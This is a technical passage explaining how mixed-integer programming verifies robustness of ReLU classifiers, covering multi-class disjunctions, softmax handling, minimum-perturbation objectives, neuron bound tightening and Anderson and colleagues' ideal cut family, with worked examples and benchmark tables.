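A digit classifier has nine wrong classes for each image, and a counterexample exists if any of them can reach the right class's score. This is a disjunction, meaning that at least one of several conditions must hold. Linear constraints alone usually cannot describe a disjunction, as with the graph of a ReLU.

The simplest approach is to solve one MILP per wrong class. Gurobi's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an example in the documentation of its machine-learning package, sets up one of these MILPs. Each of Anderson and colleagues' test problems uses one randomly chosen wrong class, so solving one doesn't by itself prove that the image is robust.

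A single MILP can cover all the classes if each wrong class j has its own selector, a binary variable cj:

score j ≥ right score − Mj·(1 − cj), and the selectors sum to at least 1.

If cj = 1, class j must score at least as high as the right class. If cj = 0, the constraint has no effect as long as Mj is at least the upper bound on the right class's score minus the lower bound on class j's score. Cheng and colleagues use selectors to require that at least k wrong classes score at least as high as the right one, with k = 2 in their experiments. Bunel and colleagues achieve a similar effect by adding max-pooling layers to the end of the network, which can express any combination of "and" and "or" conditions on the outputs. MIPVerify also accepts a set of target classes in one solve (*Single Image*).

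The single MILP can have a much weaker relaxation. Suppose every neuron is stable on some region, with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, and three classes have the scores

right = x1 + 2.2, A = 2·x1 + x2, B = 2·x1 − x2.

Solving two separate linear programs shows that the scores of A and B each stay at least 0.2 below the correct class's score. In the combined version, M is 3.2 + 3 = 6.2 for both classes. With both selectors set to 0.5, each wrong score only has to be within 3.1 of the correct one, which the input (0, 0) satisfies. The solver therefore has to branch on a selector, so it solves three linear programs instead of two.

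When a network has many unstable neurons, separate MILPs may repeat much of the same branching for every wrong class, though they can run in parallel on different machines. A combined MILP can share that work, but the solver must also search over the selectors.

Either way, eliminating classes beforehand helps. Tjeng and colleagues discard a class if the upper bound on its score is below the lower bound on another class's score. This rule would not discard A or B in the example, because their scores can reach 3 and the correct class's score can fall to 1.2. Directly bounding the difference between two scores would discard both.

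On the digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, which was trained to minimise a proven bound on the worst-case error, Tjeng and colleagues eliminated an average of 6.57 of the ten classes, and verification took 3.52 seconds per image. On a second classifier with the same architecture but trained on adversarial examples, they eliminated only 3.14 classes, and verification took 136 seconds per image. The second classifier also had more than four times as many unstable neurons, about 546 per image, so the difference in eliminated classes does not explain all of the extra time.

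Selectors can also represent a choice between input regions. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) verifies several images together. It computes bounds on the neurons of an intermediate layer for each image, then encodes the remaining layers in a single MILP for the whole batch. One selector per image determines which set of bounds applies.

### Removing softmax

Softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities, divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Exponentials are not piecewise linear, so a MILP cannot represent them exactly. It can still encode conditions on the order of the classes, and Cheng and colleagues show that it can also encode a required ratio between two probabilities.

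Suppose the condition is that class i must be at least α times as probable as class j. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels, leaving the exponential of score i on one side and α times the exponential of score j on the other. Taking logarithms gives

score i ≥ score j + ln(α).

This is linear because α is a constant. In Cheng and colleagues' example, scores of −1, 2 and 3 become probabilities of about 0.013, 0.265 and 0.721. The last two scores differ by 1, so their probabilities differ by a factor of e, about 2.72.

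A minimum probability, such as 0.9, has no equivalent of this form because it depends on the whole sum of exponentials. Bounding the ratios still gives a weaker guarantee. If one of ten classes is at least α times as probable as each of the others, its probability is at least α/(α + 9), which is about 0.74 for α = 25. Cheng and colleagues state that α = 25 ensures a probability above 0.95, but this holds in general only for two classes.

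### Finding the smallest harmful change

A verifier can look for the smallest change to an image that causes a misclassification, instead of fixing how much the image may change. The output condition becomes a constraint, and the objective is to minimise the distance from the original image. The minimum distance determines whether the network is robust on that image for any limit on the perturbation size.

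The choice of distance determines whether the program stays a MILP. The l∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel. Tjeng and colleagues represent it with one extra variable e, constrained to be at least x′j − xj and at least xj − x′j for every pixel j, where x is the original image and x′ the changed one. The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, so each pixel has its own variable with the same two limits, and the objective minimises their total. Neither distance needs extra binaries, because minimisation pushes these variables down to their true values. The l2 distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes. Minimising the sum of squares gives the same answer, but it makes the objective quadratic, so the program requires a mixed-integer quadratic solver.

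In the small network, the input (0, 0.5) gives an output of 0.5. The nearest inputs with an output of at least 1 are:

| Distance | Smallest change | A nearest input |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 0.25 | (0.25, 0.75) |
| l1 | 0.5 | (0, 1) |
| l2 | About 0.354 | (0.25, 0.75) |

Cheng and colleagues let the original input vary too, which gives a guarantee for the whole network instead of one image. Their program needs the network's outputs for both the original and the changed input. It finds the smallest l1 change that can make k other classes match or beat a class that was originally at least α times as probable as any other. A higher α limits the search to inputs that the network classifies more confidently, which can tolerate larger changes. For one output class of a game-playing network with 27 inputs and 15 hidden neurons, raising α from 1.1 to 1.7 increased the smallest change from 0.15 to 1.27.

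The l0 distance, which is the number of pixels that change, is harder to encode. A standard MILP formulation needs a binary variable for each pixel to record whether it has changed, in addition to the binary variables for unstable neurons. In the *FocusBranch* (2026) experiments, a MILP verifier using Gurobi could not verify any of the convolutional test cases in which three to six pixels could change.

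## Why do bounds on each neuron matter so much, and how are they computed?

The encodings so far assume that the bounds l and u on each pre-activation are given. These bounds are easy to find in the first hidden layer. For deeper neurons, the choice is between loose bounds that take almost no time to compute and tight ones that can take longer than the verification itself. On the digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues spent 3.44 seconds per image computing bounds and only 0.08 seconds solving the MILP that used them.

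### What a loose bound costs

Bounds determine which neurons are unstable and need a binary variable. For those neurons, they also set the slope and height of the triangle's upper edge. If we replace the correct bounds of −2 and 2 in the small network with −M and M, for any M of at least 2, each relaxed neuron can output up to (s + M)/2, and the two limits add to x1 + M. The relaxation's maximum is then M + 1, which is 3 for M = 2 and 11 for M = 10, while the true maximum stays at 2.

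The search also gets longer. In the proof that the output never exceeds 2.5, the bound in the branch where h1 is inactive rises from 2 to (2 + M)/2. With M = 10 this bound is 6, which is above 2.5, so the solver has to fix both neurons in every branch, and the proof takes seven linear programs instead of five.

Loose bounds also affect later layers. Add a neuron to the small network in a second hidden layer:

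h3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2.5).

Since h1 + h2 is never more than 2, the pre-activation s3 is never more than −0.5, and h3 always outputs 0. A program may not detect this, depending on how it bounds s3. The ranges of h1 and h2, each from 0 to 2, give an upper bound of 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. The LP relaxation of the first layer gives 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. Both bounds are positive, so with either one h3 gets a binary variable it doesn't need.

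| Source of the bounds on s3 | Lower bound | Upper bound | Status of h3 | Largest output of h3 in the LP relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges of h1 and h2 | −2.5 | 1.5 | Unstable | 1.125 |
| LP relaxation | −2.5 | 0.5 | Unstable | 0.5 |
| Exact | −2.5 | −0.5 | Inactive | 0 |

The 1.125 comes from the triangle for bounds −2.5 and 1.5. Its upper edge is 1.5·(s + 2.5)/4, which equals 1.125 at s = 0.5, the largest value of s3 that the first layer's relaxation allows. In a deeper network, this false output would widen the bounds of the next layer and, through them, the bounds of later layers.

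A large constant loosens the relaxation only if it is large compared with the values the neuron actually takes. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, propose shrinking the constants by rescaling a trained network. They multiply a neuron's weights and bias by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c, which leaves the network's function unchanged. The triangle also scales by c, but the division in the next layer cancels this. If h1 and h2 were ten times as large and the output weights were 0.1, the bounds would be −20 and 20, but the relaxation's maximum would still be 3. Rescaling can therefore help with numerical accuracy, but it can't tighten the relaxation.

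### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest method is interval arithmetic, also known as interval bound propagation. Take a pre-activation

s = w1·y1 + … + wn·yn + b,

where each yj lies between lj and uj. For the upper bound, use uj wherever the weight wj is positive and lj wherever it is negative. For the lower bound, do the opposite. A ReLU's output can't be negative, so before moving on to the next layer the program replaces every negative bound with 0. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network on two inputs.

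For the first hidden layer, these interval bounds are exact if the input region is a box. The formula uses one end of each input's range separately, and a box contains every combination of those endpoints. For example, s2 = x1 − x2 reaches its upper bound of 2 at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, which is a permitted input. Tjeng and colleagues therefore use only these bounds for the first layer. The argument fails if the inputs share a limit. If |x1| + |x2| could be at most 1, for example, x1 + x2 could only reach 1, but the interval upper bound would still be 2.

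It also fails from the second layer on. The upper bound of 1.5 on s3 requires h1 = 2 and h2 = 2 at the same input, but h1 = 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 = 2 only at (1, −1).

These errors multiply with depth. The width of a pre-activation's interval, u − l, is the sum of its inputs' interval widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Suppose every neuron has 100 inputs, half with weight 0.1 and half with weight −0.1, and no bias. If the pre-activations in one layer lie between −1 and 1, their ReLUs output between 0 and 1, and the next layer's intervals run from −5 to 5. Ten such layers widen the intervals almost ten million times, regardless of the values the neurons can actually take.

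Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, give this possible exponential growth and the number of binary variables as the two main reasons why solvers can handle only fairly small networks. Trained networks show the same pattern. Lastrucci, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, trained networks of different shapes to approximate a function of two inputs whose minimum is about −6.6. The average interval was about 10^10 wide in networks with roughly 200,000 parameters in 20 layers of 102 neurons, and far narrower in networks with as many parameters in two layers of 455 neurons.

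The width formula also shows that setting a weight to zero can never widen an interval, as long as the other weights stay the same. Lastrucci and colleagues prove this and find that intervals also narrow in practice when they retrain the network after removing weights. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) instead penalises wide intervals during training. Both approaches produce a different network, so neither helps someone who has to verify a network already in use.

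### Carrying linear expressions through the network

Intervals lose the information that h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs. Symbolic linear propagation keeps some of it by bounding each neuron with a linear expression instead of a number. For the small network, the upper edges of the two triangles give

h1 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 and h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2.

Substituting both into s3 = h1 + h2 − 2.5 cancels the x2 terms and gives s3 ≤ x1 − 0.5. The largest value of this bound over the box is 0.5, which can be found without solving a linear program.

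A lower bound on s3 needs a line below each ReLU, and any line y = α·s with α between 0 and 1 works. With α = 0 for both neurons, the lower bound is −2.5, which is exact. With α = 1 for both, s3 is at least 2·x1 − 2.5, which can be as low as −4.5. The best slope depends on the expression being bounded. CROWN, a widely used method of this type, sets each neuron's slope to either 0 or 1 by a fixed rule, while its successor α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes by gradient descent. Sosnin and Tsay explain in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) that α-CROWN, if run until it converges, reaches the same bounds as linear programs built from the triangles.

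For each layer, the program has to substitute all the way back to the input, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. The substitutions are matrix multiplications, which suit the graphics processors that specialised verifiers use. The resulting bounds are just as valid in a MILP. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), for example, uses CROWN instead of interval arithmetic to compute the constants for an encoding like that of Tjeng and colleagues.

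### Two linear programs per neuron

Optimisation-based bound tightening obtains each bound by solving an optimisation problem. The method works through the layers in order. For each neuron, it encodes all earlier layers using the bounds already found, then maximises and minimises the neuron's pre-activation. If it relaxes the binary variables, both problems are linear programs. For h3, the maximum is 0.5.

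Tightening the bounds in a network with 1,000 neurons after its first layer takes 2,000 linear programs, one for each lower and upper bound, and those for the last layers are almost as large as the relaxation of the whole network. The bounds of neurons in the same layer don't depend on each other, so their linear programs can be solved in parallel.

In 2025, Plate and colleagues compared bounds from linear programs with bounds from interval arithmetic on 1,080 networks with one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons. Linear programs reduced the average interval width to 0.54 times its value under interval arithmetic and raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points. In one ten-layer network, they made the last layer's constants about 100 times smaller, although the constants still grew exponentially from layer to layer.

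For h3, linear propagation and linear programming give the same bound because both use the triangle. Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024) note in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* that intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN can't give tighter bounds than linear programs of this kind. A bound below 0.5 requires either a tighter relaxation of each neuron or the binary variables themselves.

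### Exact bounds from MILPs

If the program keeps the binary variables, the same two problems become MILPs and give the tightest possible bounds. The upper bound for s3 is −0.5, so h3 is inactive. But each of these MILPs is itself a verification problem, on the network cut off at the neuron being bounded.

The solver doesn't have to finish. While it maximises a pre-activation, its dual bound is always a valid upper bound. Tjeng and colleagues point out that the solver can therefore stop early and use this bound, although Cheng and colleagues had asserted otherwise. For s3, the dual bound is 0.5 after the first relaxation. Splitting on h1 gives 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 in one branch and 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 in the other, so the bound is still 0.5. It falls to −0.5 only after the solver has also split on h2. Stopping before then would give a valid bound, but no tighter than the one from the first relaxation.

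The best value found so far cannot replace the dual bound as an upper bound, because another input may give a higher value. For example, s3 is −1.5 at the input (0.5, 0) but reaches −0.5 at (1, 0).

There are several ways to make these MILPs cheaper:

- **Stop when the sign is settled.** Zhao and colleagues end the maximisation as soon as the upper bound falls to 0, and the minimisation as soon as the lower bound rises above 0. The neuron is then stable, and its exact range no longer matters.
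- **Keep only some of the binaries.** *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) keeps binary variables for a chosen set of unstable neurons and relaxes the rest. The result depends on the choice. Keeping only the binary of h1 would leave the bound on s3 at 0.5.
- **Include only some of the layers.** Zhao and colleagues use a rolling horizon, a window of a few layers that moves through the network. To bound a neuron in layer 5 with a window of three layers, the MILP starts from the outputs of layer 2 and lets each of them vary independently within the range already found.

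A short window ignores some of the dependence between neurons. If the window for h3 began at the outputs of the first layer, h1 and h2 could both be 2 again, and the bound would return to 1.5. Zhao and colleagues tested different window lengths on one hard problem. With a window of two layers, no neuron in the third or fourth ReLU layer became stable. With three layers, almost as many neurons became stable there as when the MILPs included every earlier layer.

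### Progressive tightening

Most neurons don't need a slow bounding method. Once a bound shows that a neuron is inactive, tightening it doesn't change the encoding, which is y = 0 either way. Tjeng and colleagues' MIPVerify software therefore uses an algorithm called progressive bounds tightening. It applies methods to each neuron in order from fastest to slowest (interval arithmetic and then linear programming, in their experiments) and stops once the bounds show whether the neuron is active or inactive.

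1. Start with l = −∞ and u = ∞.
2. Compute an upper bound with the cheapest method and keep it if it is lower than u. If u ≤ 0, stop, because the neuron is inactive.
3. Compute a lower bound with the same method and keep it if it is higher than l. If l ≥ 0, stop, because the neuron is active.
4. Otherwise repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next method on the list.
5. If no methods remain, treat the neuron as unstable and use the best l and u found.

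Three versions of h3 with different biases show how the effort varies:

| Neuron | Upper bound from intervals | Upper bound from an LP | Linear programs solved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(h1 + h2 − 5) | −1 | Not needed | 0 | Inactive |
| ReLU(h1 + h2 − 3.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Inactive |
| ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Treated as unstable |

With MILPs as a third method, the algorithm would also determine that the last neuron is inactive. For max-pooling, the algorithm stops refining a candidate's bounds once its upper bound is below another candidate's lower bound.

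Tjeng and colleagues removed this and two other features, one at a time, to test what each contributes. They again used the classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and a limit of 0.1 per pixel. Its images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. All times are averages per image.

| Version of the verifier | Computing bounds | Main solve | Total | Search nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
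| Complete | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Without progressive tightening | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Without the restricted input region | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| Without separate lower and upper constants | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3% |

Without progressive tightening, the verifier uses linear programs from the start. This more than doubles the time spent on bounds but doesn't change the number of search nodes, so progressive tightening doesn't weaken the encoding.

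In the third version, the bounds have to hold for every possible image, not just for those within 0.1 of the image being tested, so a program can compute them once and reuse them for all test images. That calculation took 3,593 seconds, which the table leaves out. Spread over the 10,000 MNIST test images, it would add only about 0.36 seconds to each. Reusing the bounds saves two seconds per image on computing them but adds 56 seconds to the main solve, because far fewer neurons are stable when every pixel can take any value.

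All these figures come from one network, and its training had made it unusually easy to verify. More than 95% of the images needed no branching. On a network with more unstable neurons, the main solve would take a larger share of the time.

### When does tightening pay for itself?

Tighter bounds shorten the main solve but take time to compute. Whether they save time overall depends on how deep the network is, how often the bounds can be reused and how many processors are available.

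*Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) compared bounds from MILPs, linear programs (LPs) and a simple formula on 96 MNIST networks. The formula gives every neuron in a layer the same symmetric range (−6.5 to 6.5 for s3), so its bounds are even looser than those from interval arithmetic. The LP bounds were close to the MILP bounds on most networks. In the worst case, on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, the LP bound was twice the MILP bound, and the relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer.

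Badilla and colleagues then used the bounds in verification problems where each pixel could change by up to 0.18, with a time limit of one hour per problem. On shallow networks, the simple formula did as well as the other two methods. On networks with two layers of 800 neurons, LP bounds led to better results than MILP bounds, even though they are looser. MILP bounds did best on the deepest networks and led to the most problems solved to optimality overall, but LP bounds brought more problems to within 1% of the optimum. The hour did not include the time spent computing bounds, which favours the MILPs. Badilla and colleagues recommend linear programs as a rule of thumb, and suggest trying the simple formula in the first layers, linear programs in the middle and MILPs in the deepest ones.

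Zhao and colleagues did include the time spent computing bounds. They used 85 MNIST problems from VNN-COMP, on networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer, and allowed 20 minutes for each problem. In the table, the relaxation's bound is a bound on the margin by which the property holds, so it must be at least 0 to prove the property without branching.

| Source of the bounds | Unstable neurons | Average width | Relaxation's bound | Problems decided | Time for bounds | Time for the main solve |
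|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 634 | 2,028 | −25,232 | 37 | 3.5 s | 709 s |
| CROWN | 302 | 96 | −1,169 | 62 | 3.5 s | 346 s |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 54 | −578 | 61 | 4.9 s | 341 s |
| MILPs with all earlier layers | 102 | 12.9 | −0.6 | 79 | 121 s | 81 s |
| MILPs with a rolling horizon | 102 | 12.4 | −25 | 80 | 90 s | 65 s |

Replacing interval bounds with CROWN bounds takes almost no extra time and halves both the number of unstable neurons and the time for the main solve. Computing the bounds with MILPs reduces the number of unstable neurons by another two thirds. MILPs over a window of only a few layers give slightly tighter bounds here than MILPs over all earlier layers, although in principle they should be looser. This is probably because each MILP is limited to 30 seconds, and a smaller one gets closer to its optimum in that time. The relaxation's bound is worse with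 the window, −25 against −0.6, possibly because a few hard problems dominate the average.

The MILPs ran on 512 processor threads, so 90 seconds of bound tightening can amount to almost 13 hours of single-thread work. On an ordinary desktop computer, that work would use up all 20 minutes before the main solve began. Even with 512 threads, intervals and CROWN decided more problems when the time limit was short. With longer limits, the MILP bounds settled several problems that had been hard for other complete verifiers. One of them, which no verifier in the competition had solved, took less than five minutes.

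Plate and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion in 2025 and left out MILP tightening, arguing that it soon takes more time than it saves. On the problems that the solver finished with both kinds of bounds, LP bounds cut the solve time to 0.57 times that with interval bounds, but the number of problems it finished hardly changed. They solved one problem per network, with a limit of 300 seconds, so a long preparation had little chance to save more time than it took.

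Reusing the bounds for several solves can reverse this. Sosnin and Tsay studied networks trained to imitate a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. To find which states the system can reach after four steps, they joined four copies of the network into one MILP. Each solve gives a limit on the reachable set in one direction. Describing the set takes several directions, but the neuron bounds are the same for all of them. The table gives their average times for networks with six layers of ten neurons. The last two columns are totals that assume every direction takes the average time.

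| Source of the bounds | Time for bounds | Time per solve | Solved within an hour | Total, one direction | Total, ten directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 of 100 | 996 s | 9,963 s |
| α-CROWN | 65 s | 572 s | 82 of 100 | 637 s | 5,783 s |
| Linear programs | 9.4 s | 423 s | 86 of 100 | 433 s | 4,241 s |
| MILPs | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 100 of 100 | 1,132 s | 1,183 s |

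For a single direction, tightening the bounds with linear programs is the best choice in this table, and tightening them with MILPs is slower than using interval bounds alone. From the third direction on, MILPs are the fastest. For networks with a single layer of 60 neurons, where the bounds that take less computation are already fairly tight, MILPs overtake linear programs only at the twelfth direction. The times per solve cover only problems that the solver finished with every set of bounds, so they probably understate the advantage of tighter bounds.

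Sosnin and Tsay also computed the largest difference between the network's decision and that of the original controller. This problem involves only one copy of the network, and bounding its neurons took just 5.5 seconds, even with MILPs. Tightening the bounds was worthwhile, but it reduced the average solve time only from 1,238 to 885 seconds, because most of the difficulty came from the encoding of the original controller, which bounds on the network's neurons do not simplify.

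Bounds can also improve during the search. In the branch where h1 is inactive, s3 equals h2 − 2.5, which is at most −0.5, so interval arithmetic is now enough to show that h3 is inactive. But recalculating bounds in every branch takes a lot of computation. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), existing specialised verifiers compute the bounds on hidden neurons once at the start and then tighten only those of the final layer. The paper proposes a less computationally demanding way to update bounds, using graphics processors.

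## What is the tightest formulation of a single neuron?

Better bounds cannot remove all the error in the LP relaxation. Both pre-activations in the small network have exact bounds of −2 and 2, yet the relaxation's maximum is 3, while the true maximum is 2. The triangle is the tightest convex region for a neuron when only s, l and u are known. But s is a weighted sum of several inputs, each with its own range, and a formulation that uses those ranges can be tighter.

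### What big-M ignores

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the problem with the neuron y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5), where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The exact bounds on s are −1.5 and 0.5, so the big-M constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x1 + x2 − 1.5, y ≤ 0.5·z, y ≤ x1 + x2 − 1.5 + 1.5·(1 − z).

At the input (1, 0), s is −0.5 and the true output is 0. But with z = 0.5, both upper limits on y equal 0.25, so the relaxation allows an output of 0.25.

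The real neuron always satisfies y ≤ 0.5·x2. For any fixed x1, the output is a convex function of x2, so between x2 = 0 and x2 = 1 it never rises above the straight line joining its endpoint values, which are 0 at x2 = 0 and at most 0.5 at x2 = 1. Adding y ≤ 0.5·x2 therefore removes the false point without excluding any point the neuron can produce.

Big-M doesn't imply this inequality because its bounds on y depend only on s. The inputs (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both have s = −0.5. Every convex relaxation must allow y = 0.25 at (0.5, 0.5), since that input is halfway between (0, 0), where the output is 0, and (1, 1), where it is 0.5. But (1, 0) is a corner of the square, so it doesn't lie between any two other permitted inputs, and the tightest convex relaxation allows only the real output there.

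The error can grow with the number of inputs. In another example from Anderson and colleagues, s is the sum of n inputs, each between −γ and γ, with n even. At the corner where the inputs alternate between γ and −γ, s is 0 and so is the neuron's real output. But s ranges from −nγ to nγ over all inputs, so the triangle allows any output up to nγ/2 at that corner. With γ = 1, the error is up to 1 for two inputs and 50 for a hundred. The neuron h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) in the small network is the two-input case. At (1, −1) it outputs 0, but the relaxation allows 1.

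### Copying the inputs

One remedy is an extended formulation, which adds auxiliary continuous variables. The standard one for a ReLU splits the input vector x into two vectors, p for the inactive phase and q for the active phase. If input i ranges from Li to Ui, the constraints are:

- x = p + q
- w·p + b·(1 − z) ≤ 0
- y = w·q + b·z and y ≥ 0
- (1 − z)·Li ≤ pi ≤ (1 − z)·Ui for every input i
- z·Li ≤ qi ≤ z·Ui for every input i

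Setting z = 1 gives the active phase of the ReLU. All entries of p are then 0, so q = x and y = w·x + b, which must be at least 0. Setting z = 0 gives the inactive phase. All entries of q are then 0, so p = x, y = 0 and w·x + b must be at most 0.

For a fractional z, dividing p by 1 − z and q by z gives two inputs inside the box, one where s is at most 0 and one where s is at least 0. The input x is their average, with weights 1 − z and z, and y is the same weighted average of the neuron's outputs at those two inputs. Every point of the relaxation is therefore an average of two points on the neuron's graph, which makes the formulation sharp. It is also ideal. In the example, (1, 0) is a corner of the box, so both inputs in the average must be (1, 0). The neuron is inactive there, which leaves only z = 0 and y = 0.

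The disadvantage of the extended formulation is its size. The equation x = p + q eliminates one of the copies, but every neuron still needs its own copy of all its inputs. After the pre-activations and final outputs are substituted out, a big-M encoding has one continuous variable per network input and one per neuron. The extended formulation adds one per connection between a neuron and its inputs. For the image classifier with 784 pixels and three layers of eight ReLUs, this raises the number of continuous variables from 808 to 7,208. Anderson and colleagues add that formulations of this type often perform worse than expected in branch and bound, probably because their block structure causes degeneracy, which slows the simplex algorithm.

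### One inequality for each subset of inputs

The same tightness is possible without the copies. Let ai be the smallest value of wi·xi over the range of input i, and Ai the largest. In the extended formulation, y equals b·z plus the sum of the terms wi·qi, and the constraints limit each term in two ways:

- wi·qi ≤ Ai·z, because qi lies in the range of input i scaled by z.
- wi·qi ≤ wi·xi − ai·(1 − z), because qi = xi − pi, and wi·pi is at least ai·(1 − z).

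Replacing each term by the smaller of its two limits gives

y ≤ b·z + the sum over all i of min(Ai·z, wi·xi − ai·(1 − z)).

A minimum is not linear, but a set of linear inequalities can express it, with one inequality for each way of choosing a limit for every input. If I is the set of inputs for which we choose the limit that contains xi, the inequality is

y ≤ b·z + the sum over i in I of (wi·xi − ai·(1 − z)) + the sum over i not in I of Ai·z.

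Anderson and colleagues proved that these inequalities, together with y ≥ 0, y ≥ s and the ranges of the inputs and z, form an ideal formulation. It has one binary variable and no auxiliary continuous ones. Big-M uses only two inequalities from this family. They are y ≤ s − l·(1 − z), where I contains every input, and y ≤ u·z, where I is empty, with l and u as the interval bounds.

A neuron with n inputs has 2^n subsets, and for an unstable neuron whose weights are all non-zero, none of the inequalities is redundant. With 784 inputs there are about 10^236 of them, so a program can't write them all down. It can, however, find the most violated one in time proportional to n. Given values for x, y and z:

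1. For each input, compute Ai·z and wi·xi − ai·(1 − z), and keep the smaller.
2. Add up the values kept, plus b·z.
3. If y is larger than this total, the choices from step 1 give the most violated inequality. Otherwise, the point satisfies the whole family.

This works because each input contributes separately to the right-hand side, so the best choice for one input doesn't depend on the others. The solver can start from the big-M formulation, solve its relaxation, and add an inequality as a cut only when the current solution violates it.

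In the example, wi·xi ranges from 0 to 1 for both inputs, and the family has four members:

| Inputs in I | Inequality | Limit on y at (1, 0) with z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | y ≤ 0.5·z | 0.25 |
| x1 | y ≤ x1 − 0.5·z | 0.75 |
| x2 | y ≤ x2 − 0.5·z | −0.25 |
| x1 and x2 | y ≤ x1 + x2 − 1.5·z | 0.25 |

For x1, the smaller of 0.5 and 1 is 0.5, so the rule leaves x1 out of I. For x2, the smaller of 0.5 and 0 is 0, so the rule puts x2 in I. The resulting cut is y ≤ x2 − 0.5·z, and the point with y = 0.25 violates it by 0.5. Adding this cut to the big-M constraint y ≤ 0.5·z cancels z and gives 2·y ≤ x2, which is equivalent to the earlier inequality y ≤ 0.5·x2.

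Anderson and colleagues derive similar families for leaky ReLUs and for inputs that represent categories. A DNA sequence, for example, can enter a network as groups of four inputs, with one input in each group equal to 1 and the others equal to 0. The ideal formulation for such inputs relies on each group summing to 1, a constraint that is lost if the four inputs are only bounded separately.

### The small network without branching

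In the small network, the relaxation's maximum of 3 occurs at the input (1, 0), among others, with h1 = h2 = 1.5 and both binaries at 0.75. For h1, both x1 and x2 range from −1 to 1. The separation rule compares 0.75 with 1.25 for x1 and 0.75 with 0.25 for x2, so only x2 goes into I. The cut is

h1 ≤ x2 + (1 − z1) + z1 = 1 + x2.

Here z1 cancels without any further step. For h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), the same calculation gives h2 ≤ 1 − x2. At (1, 0), each cut limits its neuron to 1, which is the real output. Adding the two cuts gives

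h1 + h2 ≤ 2,

which is the true maximum. The solver can now prove that the output never exceeds 2.5 with two linear programs, one before the cuts and one after, instead of the five that branching took.

The number of rounds depends on which optimal solution the solver returns. If it returns the corner (1, 1), the relaxed h1 already equals the real output, so the rule finds a cut only for h2. The next relaxation still has a maximum of 3, now at (1, −1), where h1 is too large. A second round adds the cut for h1 and lowers the bound to 2.

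For the second-layer neuron h3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2.5), linear programs that use only the triangle relaxations give an upper bound of 0.5 on the pre-activation. Adding the two cuts lowers this to the exact upper bound of −0.5, so h3 is provably inactive and needs no binary variable.

### Does the extra tightness save time?

Anderson and colleagues tested the formulations on a digit classifier with 692 ReLUs, 676 in a convolutional layer and 16 in a fully connected layer. They chose 100 test images, paired each with a random wrong class, and let every pixel change by up to 0.1. They gave Gurobi 30 minutes and one processor thread to find the exact maximum of the wrong class's score minus the right class's score, which is harder than determining only the sign of that maximum.

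They trained the network twice, the second time with L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute values of the weights and pushes some of them to zero. The times and gaps in the table are shifted geometric means, a kind of average that reduces the influence of extreme values. The gap is the relative difference between the dual bound and the value of the best solution when the solver stopped.

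| Formulation | Time, standard training | Gap, standard training | Time, L1 regularisation | Gap, L1 regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M with the new cuts | 174 s | 0.53% | 9 s | 0% |
| Big-M with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 s | 6.03% | 435 s | 1.80% |
| Big-M without cuts | 1,800 s | 125.6% | 1,646 s | 21.52% |
| Extended | 890 s | 1.26% | 1,120 s | 3.00% |

With standard training, big-M with Gurobi's cuts failed to finish 79 of the 100 problems, and the extended formulation failed to finish 19. The new cuts were fastest on 81 problems and the extended formulation on six. The runs with the new cuts had Gurobi's general-purpose cuts switched off, so the sevenfold speed-up over ordinary big-M comes from replacing Gurobi's cuts with the new ones.

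L1 regularisation increased the average share of stable ReLUs from 28% to 73% and raised the classifier's accuracy from 97.2% to 98.0%. With the new cuts, the solver finished every problem in under two minutes, and 69 in under ten seconds. With ordinary big-M, it solved 70 problems within the time limit. The extended formulation became slower, even though the network had far fewer unstable neurons.

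A shorter version of the paper includes a larger classifier, with 3,604 ReLUs, in the same comparison. The verification problems for this classifier were too hard to solve completely, so the experiment measured only the bound before branching. A bound below 0 would prove robustness.

| Formulation | Average bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M without cuts | 302 | 3 s |
| Big-M with the new cuts | 255 | 8 s |
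| Big-M with Gurobi's own cuts | 247 | 613 s |
| Big-M with Gurobi's own cuts, stopped after 15 s | 290 | 15 s |
| Extended | None | Over 1,800 s |

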